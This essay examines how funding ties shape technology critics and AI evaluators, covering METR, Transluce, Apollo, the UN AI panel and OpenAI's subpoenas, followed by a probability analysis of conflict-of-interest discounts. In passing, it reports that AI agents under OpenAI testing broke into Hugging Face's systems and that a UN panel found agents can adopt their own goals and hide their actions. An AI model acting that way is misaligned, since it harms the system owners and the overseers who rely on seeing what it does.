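Campaigners and auditors who challenge technology companies also have to pay their staff. Some accept money from the companies, and others depend on donors who own shares in them.

### Advocacy groups and their corporate partners

Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, an anti-monopoly programme at the Washington think tank New America. The Intercept (2017) reported that Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million over the years. In June 2016 Open Markets held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about monopolies. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted to know why Google had not heard about the event in advance. She told Lynn to "just THINK about how you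 are imperilling funding for others".

A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. *The New York Times* reported that Schmidt told Slaughter he was unhappy about the statement. It disappeared from New America's website for a time. A couple of days later, according to Benton's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, Slaughter told Lynn that his programme would have to leave New America. Nearly ten full-time employees and unpaid fellows had to leave with him.

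In a 2017 New America statement, Slaughter said it was "absolutely false" that Google had lobbied for the expulsion, and that the team's views were not news to Google after more than ten years. She attributed the expulsion to Lynn's conduct towards colleagues, which she said had troubled her for over a year. Henry Farrell notes in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* that Schmidt also denied any connection. Lynn replied that Slaughter had told him on 29 June that Google's reaction was the reason. He also said he had told colleagues about the 2016 conference and invited another New America team to co-sponsor it. New America released only Slaughter's emails, and The Intercept obtained Lynn's replies.

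Slaughter's 2016 email is the strongest evidence because she wrote it a year before she had a dismissal to defend. It shows that she considered the effect on fundraising when assessing an event that was critical of Google, but not that Google asked for anything in 2017. New America had kept the Open Markets team for years while taking Google's money, so criticism alone had not led it to drop the team. By 2017, however, a prominent senator had taken up the team's argument and a regulator had acted against Google, which gave the company more reason to object.

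Access Now, by contrast, left a corporate partnership by choice. It resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, about a year after joining. When it joined, it said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that governments needed to follow them with binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it described an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had also come to favour a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which several member companies would have had trouble accepting.

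Terah Lyons, executive director of the Partnership on AI, told VentureBeat that it worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, a claim outsiders can't easily check. Access Now gave up its seat but lost no income, so leaving was easy. A small charity that relied on the Partnership for contacts or travel money might have stayed and complained privately.

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a $23 million academy to train 400,000 teachers to use AI. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million (a fifth of it in technical resources), and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The companies want schools as customers, and the union wants its members to have a say in how AI enters their classrooms. A training academy serves both aims, so the union may not have changed its position on anything.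 But a union with $23 million to spend on teaching people to use AI is less likely to campaign for keeping AI out of primary schools.

In January 2026 the union left the social network X because X's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of children. X was not one of the academy's funders, and Grok competes with their chatbots. The union's response to complaints about the funders' chatbots would be better evidence of whether funding affects its positions. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

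### Who pays the people who test AI models?

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and report on the risks of its systems. Later that month more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of twelve organisations that test AI models.

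The letter says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and have the same access as a company's senior risk staff. They also need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that the forum's members are not independent themselves. He had led the counts of company ties in social media research, and he described similar ties in AI evaluation. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI catastrophe as a leading concern. The charities fund the evaluators,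 and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had been an adviser at OpenAI and then a programme director at one of the charities.

Bak-Coleman asked how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He expected people to reply that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees had sold theirs, but he argued that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions and that the public has to be able to trust it.

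Public records support much of the description. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. It funds Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI's progress and runs a well-known mathematics test for AI models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 alone. AI evaluators have chosen quite different ways to fund their work.

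METR, a non-profit that assesses whether advanced AI could escape its developers' control, relies on donations. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to such donations within limits. She also admitted that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The companies still give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units of text for which they charge customers. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

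Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations came without conditions. Apollo Research, by contrast, charges the companies it evaluates. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks for the market rate, refuses pay that depends on the result and takes no other grants from those companies.

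| Evaluator | Main source of money | Remaining reason to please an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations and individual donors | Free tokens, and permission to come back |
| Transluce | Donations, 38% of them in 2025 from Anthropic and OpenAI employees | Donors whose wealth may rise with the company's value |
| Apollo Research | Fees from companies it evaluates | The next contract |

Apollo's arrangement looks the most like the salary Sinclair described, although a direct fee is at least easy for readers to see. Transluce faces a different risk. A third of its revenue came from people at one company, and a slump in that company's shares could cut its income even if no one there disapproved of its work.

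*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) is the harshest case against METR. Gyges cited the free tokens, a $10 million grant that METR received through the RAND Corporation with money from Coefficient Giving, and friendships between METR's staff and people at AI companies, which METR had itself disclosed. Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had always meant the RAND money for METR, but conceded that there was no proof. The better objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators.

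### Which way would the money push?

Bak-Coleman's argument leaves the direction of any bias unclear. A donor who holds Anthropic shares gains if an evaluator reports that Anthropic's models are safe. But the same donor's charity funds evaluators out of concern about AI's dangers, so an evaluator that found little danger would weaken the case for its own funding. The two interests could cancel out, or one could dominate, and nobody has compared evaluators' findings with their donors' holdings to find out.

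A single result can be difficult to interpret as evidence of an evaluator's independence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Publicly disagreeing with the company is some evidence of independence, though it would be stronger evidence if the disagreement had clearly hurt Anthropic. A finding that its models are becoming powerful may alarm legislators, but it also shows customers that the product works.

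Evaluators depend on companies for information as well as money. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, so its independence matters more than it would in an open study.

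OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, with staff from four organisations. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had very narrow access and could not see the company's internal messages. Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators who hope for deeper access have a reason to be tactful, regardless of who pays them.

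### The evaluators' own tests

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full and show how the people concerned contributed. Staff must then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is better than asking staff whether they feel biased, because the bias blind spot makes their answers unreliable. But METR's own staff still have to imagine the outsider's reaction. The policy also covers only the people working on an assessment, while Bak-Coleman applied its test to the whole network of donors, for which a reasonable person's reaction is much harder to judge.

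After Bak-Coleman's article, people involved in the forum pointed him to its published standard, AEF-1. He replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that it was full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the company under test, so it misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests in the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded that no staff simultaneously worked for it.

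That answer was correct. The checklist missed the job talks, but METR disclosed them in its own disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source. His other cases are more concerning. One researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of the model. Bak-Coleman also reports that another researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but his cases support the narrower claim that the standard could not detect capture if it happened.

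Some financial ties could make an evaluator too harsh. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025, so OpenAI may be giving access to a company that its rival partly owns. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not forbid it.

Companies also choose definitions of independence that suit their choice of evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. It names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it meets this standard. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a major business partnership, under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's models. The forum's letter would rule out an evaluator with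 "other significant commercial business" with the company, which this partnership appears to be.

METR's critics have also pointed to a family tie. Maria Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. This answer is relevant but incomplete, because people usually discuss a board seat before taking it. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit and that former employees understand the systems best. This is probably true, so a strict rule against ties would exclude many of the most competent evaluators.

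### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has tried to provide expertise independent of any company through its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first short report, about the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to his headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which does not necessarily mean it accepted that they changed any finding.

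The UN had described the panel in firmer terms. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a 2026 press release from the UN Scientific Panel on AI, calls the members "independent experts". According to a briefing summary in Citizen Portal, a UN official said at the panel's launch that members would serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, with safeguards against conflicts of interest when they dealt with private laboratories.

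Other critics had already found the panel's safeguards weak. The panel names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is part of the same eBay fortune that helped pay for the MIT and Harvard ethics fund. But Tech Policy Press pointed out that the panel's preliminary report gave no amounts and did not explain how it manages donors' influence or members' interests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the resolution that created the panel did not specify how it would set its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. That arrangement has a drawback too, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

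In its report on the break-in, the panel criticized OpenAI and found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. If donors with shares in AI companies wanted reassurance, they did not get it, but they might have wanted something else. In July, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) had complained in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI pushes the people who build it out of view, and that warnings about extinction work as free advertising for the industry. The September press release fits the first complaint rather well, since it contains the phrase "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without naming who overlooked them.

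### What critics stand to gain

Sinclair's remark applies to critics as literally as to anyone else. Someone who works for a charity founded to prevent an AI catastrophe has a salary that depends on the catastrophe being a serious possibility, and would have to look for another job if they decided the danger was small.

Writers can also earn money from books that raise alarm about AI, even when their warnings conflict. In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, while *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, argued that the industry has oversold what AI can do. Each pair would lose readers by adopting the other's view, and since they can't both be right, at least one pair has a stake in a mistaken view. Hanna works at a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded with several million dollars from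 foundations after leaving Google. That funding made Gebru independent of Google's managers but answerable to donors who had backed a critic of Google.

Studies in this field mostly measure ties to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, for example, counted ties to four companies, so a psychologist with a grant from a foundation that campaigns against social media would have appeared independent. Including such grants would show whether critics' findings also lean towards their funders' views. Critics do face one check that company-funded researchers often escape, because a large company has the money and motive to attack a weak study that criticises it, while nobody has much reason to spend money attacking one that praises it.

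Bak-Coleman has a stake in the question too. Much of his recent research is about industry influence, and an article that found AI evaluators to be independent would have attracted less notice. He also dismisses claims that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he disagrees with many evaluators about the subject as well as their funding. He discloses that he was applying for jobs and used AI to help draw his diagram of the network. Readers can check the links in the diagram, which matters more than his motives.

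Other attacks on the evaluators are harder to check because they barely concern evaluation. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, describes METR's chief executive as an advocate of open borders and notes that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets over half its money from the US government. The group wants readers to see AI safety as a successor to what it calls the censorship industry. Her opinion about immigration has no bearing on whether she has measured an AI model correctly. RAND's government funding might matter if the government wanted a particular result, but the group does not say in its summary what that result would be.

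Money from a competitor is a more serious charge, as Google's reply about Oracle showed, and OpenAI has made the same charge in court.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it and started a rival company. In 2024 he sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional business, a change that several non-profits also opposed. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. One was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation and had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the change.

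In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. When Calvin made this public in October, he said that OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that Encode had no funding from Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs another small group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone he had talked to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He said he would gladly have told the company that Musk did not fund him if it had asked only that.

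Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several organisations had joined the opposition after Musk sued, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. It was fair to ask this about a brief in a lawsuit, since American appeals courts require outside groups that file briefs to state whether one of the parties paid for them.

The explanation accounts for much less than OpenAI demanded. A list of donors would have answered the question about Musk, but the demands also covered messages to legislators about a safety bill, which would not. Demands this broad also burden a small group whatever the answer, because it has to hire lawyers and tell its contacts that OpenAI may end up with their messages. Journalists and former employees then have a reason to hesitate before writing to it. The inquiry into funding, which people usually use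 to expose pressure, therefore created some pressure itself.

One of the clearest criticisms came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He was speaking against his own interest, since he depended on OpenAI for his salary.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

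After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo therefore kept his, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign. His choice is good evidence that he meant what he said, because someone who was only posing would not have risked his shares. It is no evidence that his forecasts about AI are accurate, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

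He now directs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts of how advanced AI might develop, including dangerous outcomes, and he signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. His income no longer depends on OpenAI, but his reputation rests on having warned that AI is dangerous, so he would now be speaking against his own interest if he said the risks had fallen.

Most people who faced the same choice are not publicly known, because those who signed the agreement could not say so. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of the 13 withheld their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI.

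## When is pointing to someone's funding a good argument, and when is it a fallacy?

Companies and their critics both answer opponents by asking who funds them. Google pointed to Oracle's money behind the database of Google-funded papers, and Bak-Coleman traced the donors behind AI evaluators. Whether this is a good answer depends largely on whether the opponent has offered an argument or testimony. An argument gives reasons that anyone can check, whoever offers them, while testimony is a statement the listener accepts on the speaker's word.

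Suppose a professor with a Google grant opposes a ban on targeted advertising. She argues that small shops rely on it because they cannot afford television advertising, so a ban would help large chains. A critic can look up the price of television advertising and ask whether small shops would do just as well with ads that use no personal data. The grant is irrelevant to both points. But if the professor says only that twenty years of research have convinced her the ban is a mistake, listeners have to judge the claim by her reliability, and the grant is relevant to that.

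### Motives and mistakes

Logic textbooks call the fallacy the circumstantial ad hominem. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes it as alleging that an opponent's position comes from a self-interested motive or dogmatic bias. It is close to the genetic fallacy, accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. Both are mistakes because people also have motives for believing things that are true.

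C. S. Lewis named the habit of explaining away a view instead of refuting it "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells the story, the young Bulver hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man", and the boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". But his father was right about triangles, whatever his reasons. Lewis wrote, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". Likewise, anyone who uses Sinclair's remark against an expert first needs to show that the expert is wrong.

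Lewis's rule is right for arguments but too strict for testimony. A juror who cannot score a psychopathy test cannot show that a psychologist scored it wrongly. But if she learns that the prosecution hired him, she has good reason to rely less on his score, because the hiring side affected the scores in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment. She can discount the score without concluding that it is wrong.

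According to Scientific American, Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote several studies of ad hominem arguments, held that an attack on a person is legitimate when the facts about that person bear on the conclusion. For example, Tom Cruise's membership of the Church of Scientology is a bad reason to dismiss one of his films because it has nothing to do with his acting. *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2016) also holds that only some appeals to bias are legitimate.

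Even a relevant fact can be misused to keep someone out of a debate. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses attacks that use a person's situation to disqualify them from taking any position. *Poisoning the Well* (Walton, 2006) treats one such attack as a tactic for silencing an opponent on a subject both sides had agreed to discuss. For example, a moderator might mention that a speaker works for Google, which the audience can take into account. But if the moderator adds that nobody on Google's payroll can be honest about advertising, the audience has a reason to stop listening before the speaker has made an argument.

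People sometimes defend such attacks by comparing them with the rule that judges must withdraw from cases they have a stake in. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* replies that "arguments are not decisions". The parties to a lawsuit are bound by the judge's ruling, so they need to trust the judge, but readers can decide for themselves whether to accept a professor's argument.

### Arguments that rest partly on trust

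Most expert reports mix argument with testimony. A funded researcher might write that an app's consent screen is fair because only 2 per cent of users later change their settings. Any reader can question that reasoning, for example by pointing out that users may not be able to find the settings. But a reader without access to the company's data has to take the 2 per cent figure on trust, so the researcher's funding is relevant to whether the reader should believe it.

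In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Experts' arguments usually contain many premises that are "esoteric", meaning that laypeople cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Laypeople are also poorly equipped to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion. So most readers may be taking even a full written argument as testimony.

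Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something from a debate between experts. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more, even to a listener who cannot assess the answers. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can fake this advantage. A company can pay for coaching, so a polished performance deserves less weight when one side could afford much more coaching than the other.

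Goldman lists four other sources of evidence: whether other experts agree, each expert's qualifications and ratings, their possible interests and biases, and how often each has been right before. Interests are often the easiest to find out about, but Goldman gives them a limited role. If a listener has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing, the listener is justified in trusting the other more. Used this way, funding is a tie-breaker. Goldman suggests that past success may be the best evidence, since a layperson who could not have predicted an eclipse can still see whether it happened on the day the astronomer named. Judgments about technology ethics seldom get such a clear test. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up on the problem as Goldman framed it.

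Funding also gives readers a reason to look for what an argument leaves out. A report can omit a study that contradicts its conclusion even if every premise it states is true. Funding does not show that this has happened, but readers with limited time can use it to decide which reports to check first.

### How much should a funded opinion count?

We can use probability to calculate how much less evidence a funded expert's opinion provides. Suppose a reader initially thinks a product is 50 per cent likely to be harmful. An independent expert gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the product is safe or harmful. A funded expert leans towards the company, and calls 95 per cent of safe products and 60 per cent of harmful products safe.

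If there are 200 such products, 100 safe and 100 harmful, the independent expert calls 80 of the safe ones and 20 of the harmful ones "safe". Since 20 of those 100 products are harmful, a "safe" verdict from this expert lowers the probability of harm from 50 to 20 per cent, and a "harmful" verdict raises it to 80 per cent. The funded expert calls 95 safe products and 60 harmful ones "safe". Since 60 of those 155 products are harmful, this expert's "safe" verdict lowers the probability only to 39 per cent. The funded expert calls the other 45 products "harmful", and 40 of them are, so that verdict raises the probability to 89 per cent.

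The funded expert's statement that the product is safe is weak evidence of safety, but it is still evidence. A reader who thinks "the company paid for this, so the product must be harmful" is mistaken, because the statement lowered the probability of harm. If the expert would have said "safe" whatever the facts, that probability would have stayed at 50 per cent. At worst, bias of this kind makes testimony worthless, but it does not make it evidence for the opposite view.

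In this example, a verdict of "harmful" is stronger evidence from the funded expert than from the independent one, because for the funded expert it is testimony against interest. Drug companies were funding Robert Winkle when he reported signs of deadly side effects from the heart drugs, so his report deserved particular attention. Overall, though, the independent expert is more useful. A reader who believed every verdict would be right about 160 of the 200 products with the independent expert and about 135 with the funded one.

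These results depend on how biased the funded expert is, which a reader has to guess.

| Expert | Says "safe" about safe products | Says "safe" about harmful products | Probability of harm after "safe" | Probability of harm after "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Funded, mild bias | 95% | 30% | 24% | 93% |
| Funded, as in the example | 95% | 60% | 39% | 89% |
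| Funded, strong bias | 95% | 80% | 46% | 80% |
| Funded, verdict unrelated to the facts | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the expert still says "harmful" 5 per cent of the time, but at random, so the reader learns nothing even from that verdict. Testimony against interest is informative only if the expert's statements still depend on the evidence.

A funded expert's "harmful" is also stronger evidence than an independent expert's only if funding suppresses false alarms more than true ones. Suppose the funded expert starts with the independent expert's judgments but talks herself out of half of the "harmful" verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. She would then say "safe" about 90 per cent of safe products and 60 per cent of harmful ones. Her "safe" would leave the probability of harm at 40 per cent, almost the same as in the example, but her "harmful" would raise it only to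 80 per cent, no more than the independent expert's. It is plausible that funding suppresses false alarms more, because weak evidence is easier to explain away than strong evidence, but nobody has measured this for technology ethics.

Medicine gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Those figures cannot go straight into the table, because the companies may have tested better drugs.

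A reader also needs to identify the speaker's interest correctly, since an AI company's warning about its own model may attract customers.

### When experts agree

Two experts who both say "safe" would lower the probability of harm to 6 per cent if they made their mistakes independently. Goldman argues that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even on Coady's view, a reader has reason to ask how two experts came to agree before counting their opinions as separate evidence.

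Selection by funders is a more serious problem than imitation. A company might consult ten independent experts and publish only an opinion that calls its product safe. If the product is harmful and each expert has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly calling it safe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If the product is safe, the company is almost certain to find such an opinion. A reader who knows how the opinion was selected, and who initially put the probability of harm at 50 per cent, should therefore lower it only to 47 per cent.

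No expert in this example is biased, and the published expert's fee is a poor guide to how much weight his opinion deserves. To judge that, the reader needs to know how many other experts the company asked.

### The conflict-of-interest discount

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and the American public how much less they trust research with conflicts of interest. They invited 3,051 leading economists, of whom 18 per cent replied, and 12,336 other economists, of whom 8 per cent replied. A polling company surveyed 1,500 American adults.

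Each person read nine short summaries of research findings, mostly in economics. The researchers told them that the work was high-quality and had appeared in a reputable journal. Participants rated how much they believed each finding, then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. The researchers varied the details at random. For example, some people read that an author had received $10,000 from an interested company, while others read that the amount was $1 million.

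Learning of a conflict lowered trust by 28 per cent on average. The random assignment makes the comparisons between kinds of conflict fairly reliable, but the average comes from people reporting how much their minds had changed, in a survey they knew was about conflicts of interest. It also depends on how the researchers turned words into numbers, since they counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20 per cent and "seriously" less as 50 per cent. A conversion by GPT-4 Omni, a language model from OpenAI, gave 50 and 75 per cent, which would have made the average fall larger.

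Control over data affected trust more than the size of a payment did. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37 per cent and a $1 million fee by 44 per cent. When a credit card company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper before publication, trust fell by 52 per cent, the largest drop in the survey. When the company waived that right, trust rose by 12 per cent. This fits the distinction between argument and testimony, because readers were most suspicious when an interested company could control what they saw.

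Readers gave only limited credit for testimony against interest. When a study of a ride-sharing company used private data, trust fell by 27 per cent if the results suited the industry and by 13 per cent if they did not. By the reasoning in the worked example, a result unwelcome to the industry should have raised trust. Perhaps readers disliked being unable to check the data, whatever it showed. Economists' trust did rise by 4 per cent when an author who had written a book praising higher taxes found no benefit from them.

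Economists also lost less trust in a paper with a conflict of interest when it was in their own field. When a merger study was by an expert witness who had earned $400,000 from a private company, specialists in industrial organisation, the field that studies mergers, reduced their trust by 23 per cent and finance specialists by 39 per cent. When a trading-strategy study was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, finance specialists reduced their trust by 15 per cent and industrial organisation specialists by 36 per cent. Barrios and colleagues think each group underestimated its own colleagues' bias. This is the most likely explanation, though specialists may also feel better able to spot a bad paper in their own field.

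### From 28 per cent to 39

According to Barrios and colleagues, the 28 per cent understates how much less readers value a paper with a conflict of interest than one without. Readers know that some papers have conflicts, so they trust every paper a little less before they learn anything about its author. A disclosure then lowers trust from that already reduced level.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, λ, and combined it with the fall in trust, *r*:

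Discount = *r* / (1 − λ(1 − *r*))

They set λ at 0.39 because 38.8 per cent of the papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023 had a potential conflict. With *r* at 0.28, the formula gives a discount of 0.28 / 0.72, or 39 per cent, so a conflicted paper is worth 61 per cent as much as one without a conflict. The share of papers, the discount and the probability in the worked example all come to 39 per cent by coincidence.

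The discount depends heavily on the share of papers that readers assume have conflicts. If they expected none, it would be 28 per cent, the same as the fall in trust. If they expected the 28.7 per cent found in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, it would be 35 per cent. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter*, a broader definition of conflict put the *American Economic Review*'s share at 65 per cent over one year, which would make the discount 53 per cent. This may be why Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) said in an earlier version of the paper that a conflicted paper was worth less than half as much as one without conflicts.

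The researchers assumed that participants knew the true rate rather than asking what rate they expected, even though the participants included members of the public who have presumably never read the *American Economic Review*. The most common "conflict" in that journal was the use of restricted data, not a payment, and it counted even when the data came from a public body such as the Census Bureau.

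In an article on the 2024 version, Stucke and Bentley also ask how anyone could estimate the expected share. Their main objection is that the discount misses bias that has spread into unconflicted work. An influential early paper can narrow the questions that researchers in a field ask, and later researchers with no ties may build on it without knowing who paid for it. Stucke and Bentley call this a founder effect. Their example is the idea that antitrust law exists to protect "consumer welfare", which the Supreme Court took from a book by Robert Bork. More than 400 American court decisions since 1979 have cited the idea, but only 16 cited the book. The book was ideological, not sponsored, but the example shows how readers lose sight of a source. If Stucke and Bentley are right, discounting the conflicted papers would leave much of the bias in place.

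The word "value" causes another difficulty. Barrios and colleagues describe a paper's value as its power to change what readers believe, but they calculate it by dividing the reader's belief after reading by the belief before. A paper that changed nobody's mind would have a value of 1 instead of 0. With the error rates from one of their checks, a paper with no conflict of interest raises a reader's belief from 50 to 94 per cent. A 39 per cent discount for a conflict reduces the 94 to 57. The conflicted paper would then raise belief by 7 percentage points instead of 44, losing over four-fifths of its power to persuade.

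Barrios and colleagues ran several checks to see whether readers' distrust was reasonable. One used earlier research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to support the economy. All the papers with central-bank authors found that it significantly raised output, compared with half of the others. From this, the model predicts that a well-informed reader's trust should fall by 16 per cent on learning of the central-bank tie. They call this close to the 14.5 per cent fall in their survey for a former government expert witness. But the match is less impressive than it looks, because 14.5 is the average of two quite different results, 8 per cent when the survey did not mention the witness's pay and 21 per cent when it did.

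In another check, GPT-4 Omni's survey answers were much like the economists'. Stucke and Bentley doubt that such a model is a good stand-in for a rational reader, because it often gives biased answers to qualitative questions. GPT-4 Omni may just have learned how people write about funded research.

In the two economics journals, papers with conflicts of interest received about as many citations as papers without them. Either economists discount such papers less than they say they do, or editors had already dealt with the worst problems.

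Barrios and colleagues want academics and courts to discount papers with conflicts of interest in literature reviews, promotion decisions and legal cases. They suggest varying the discount with the type of conflict, which would be better than a flat 39 per cent, but it would also need to depend on what the paper found. Otherwise it would penalise a company-funded researcher for reporting that the company's product was harmful.

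### How the charge goes wrong

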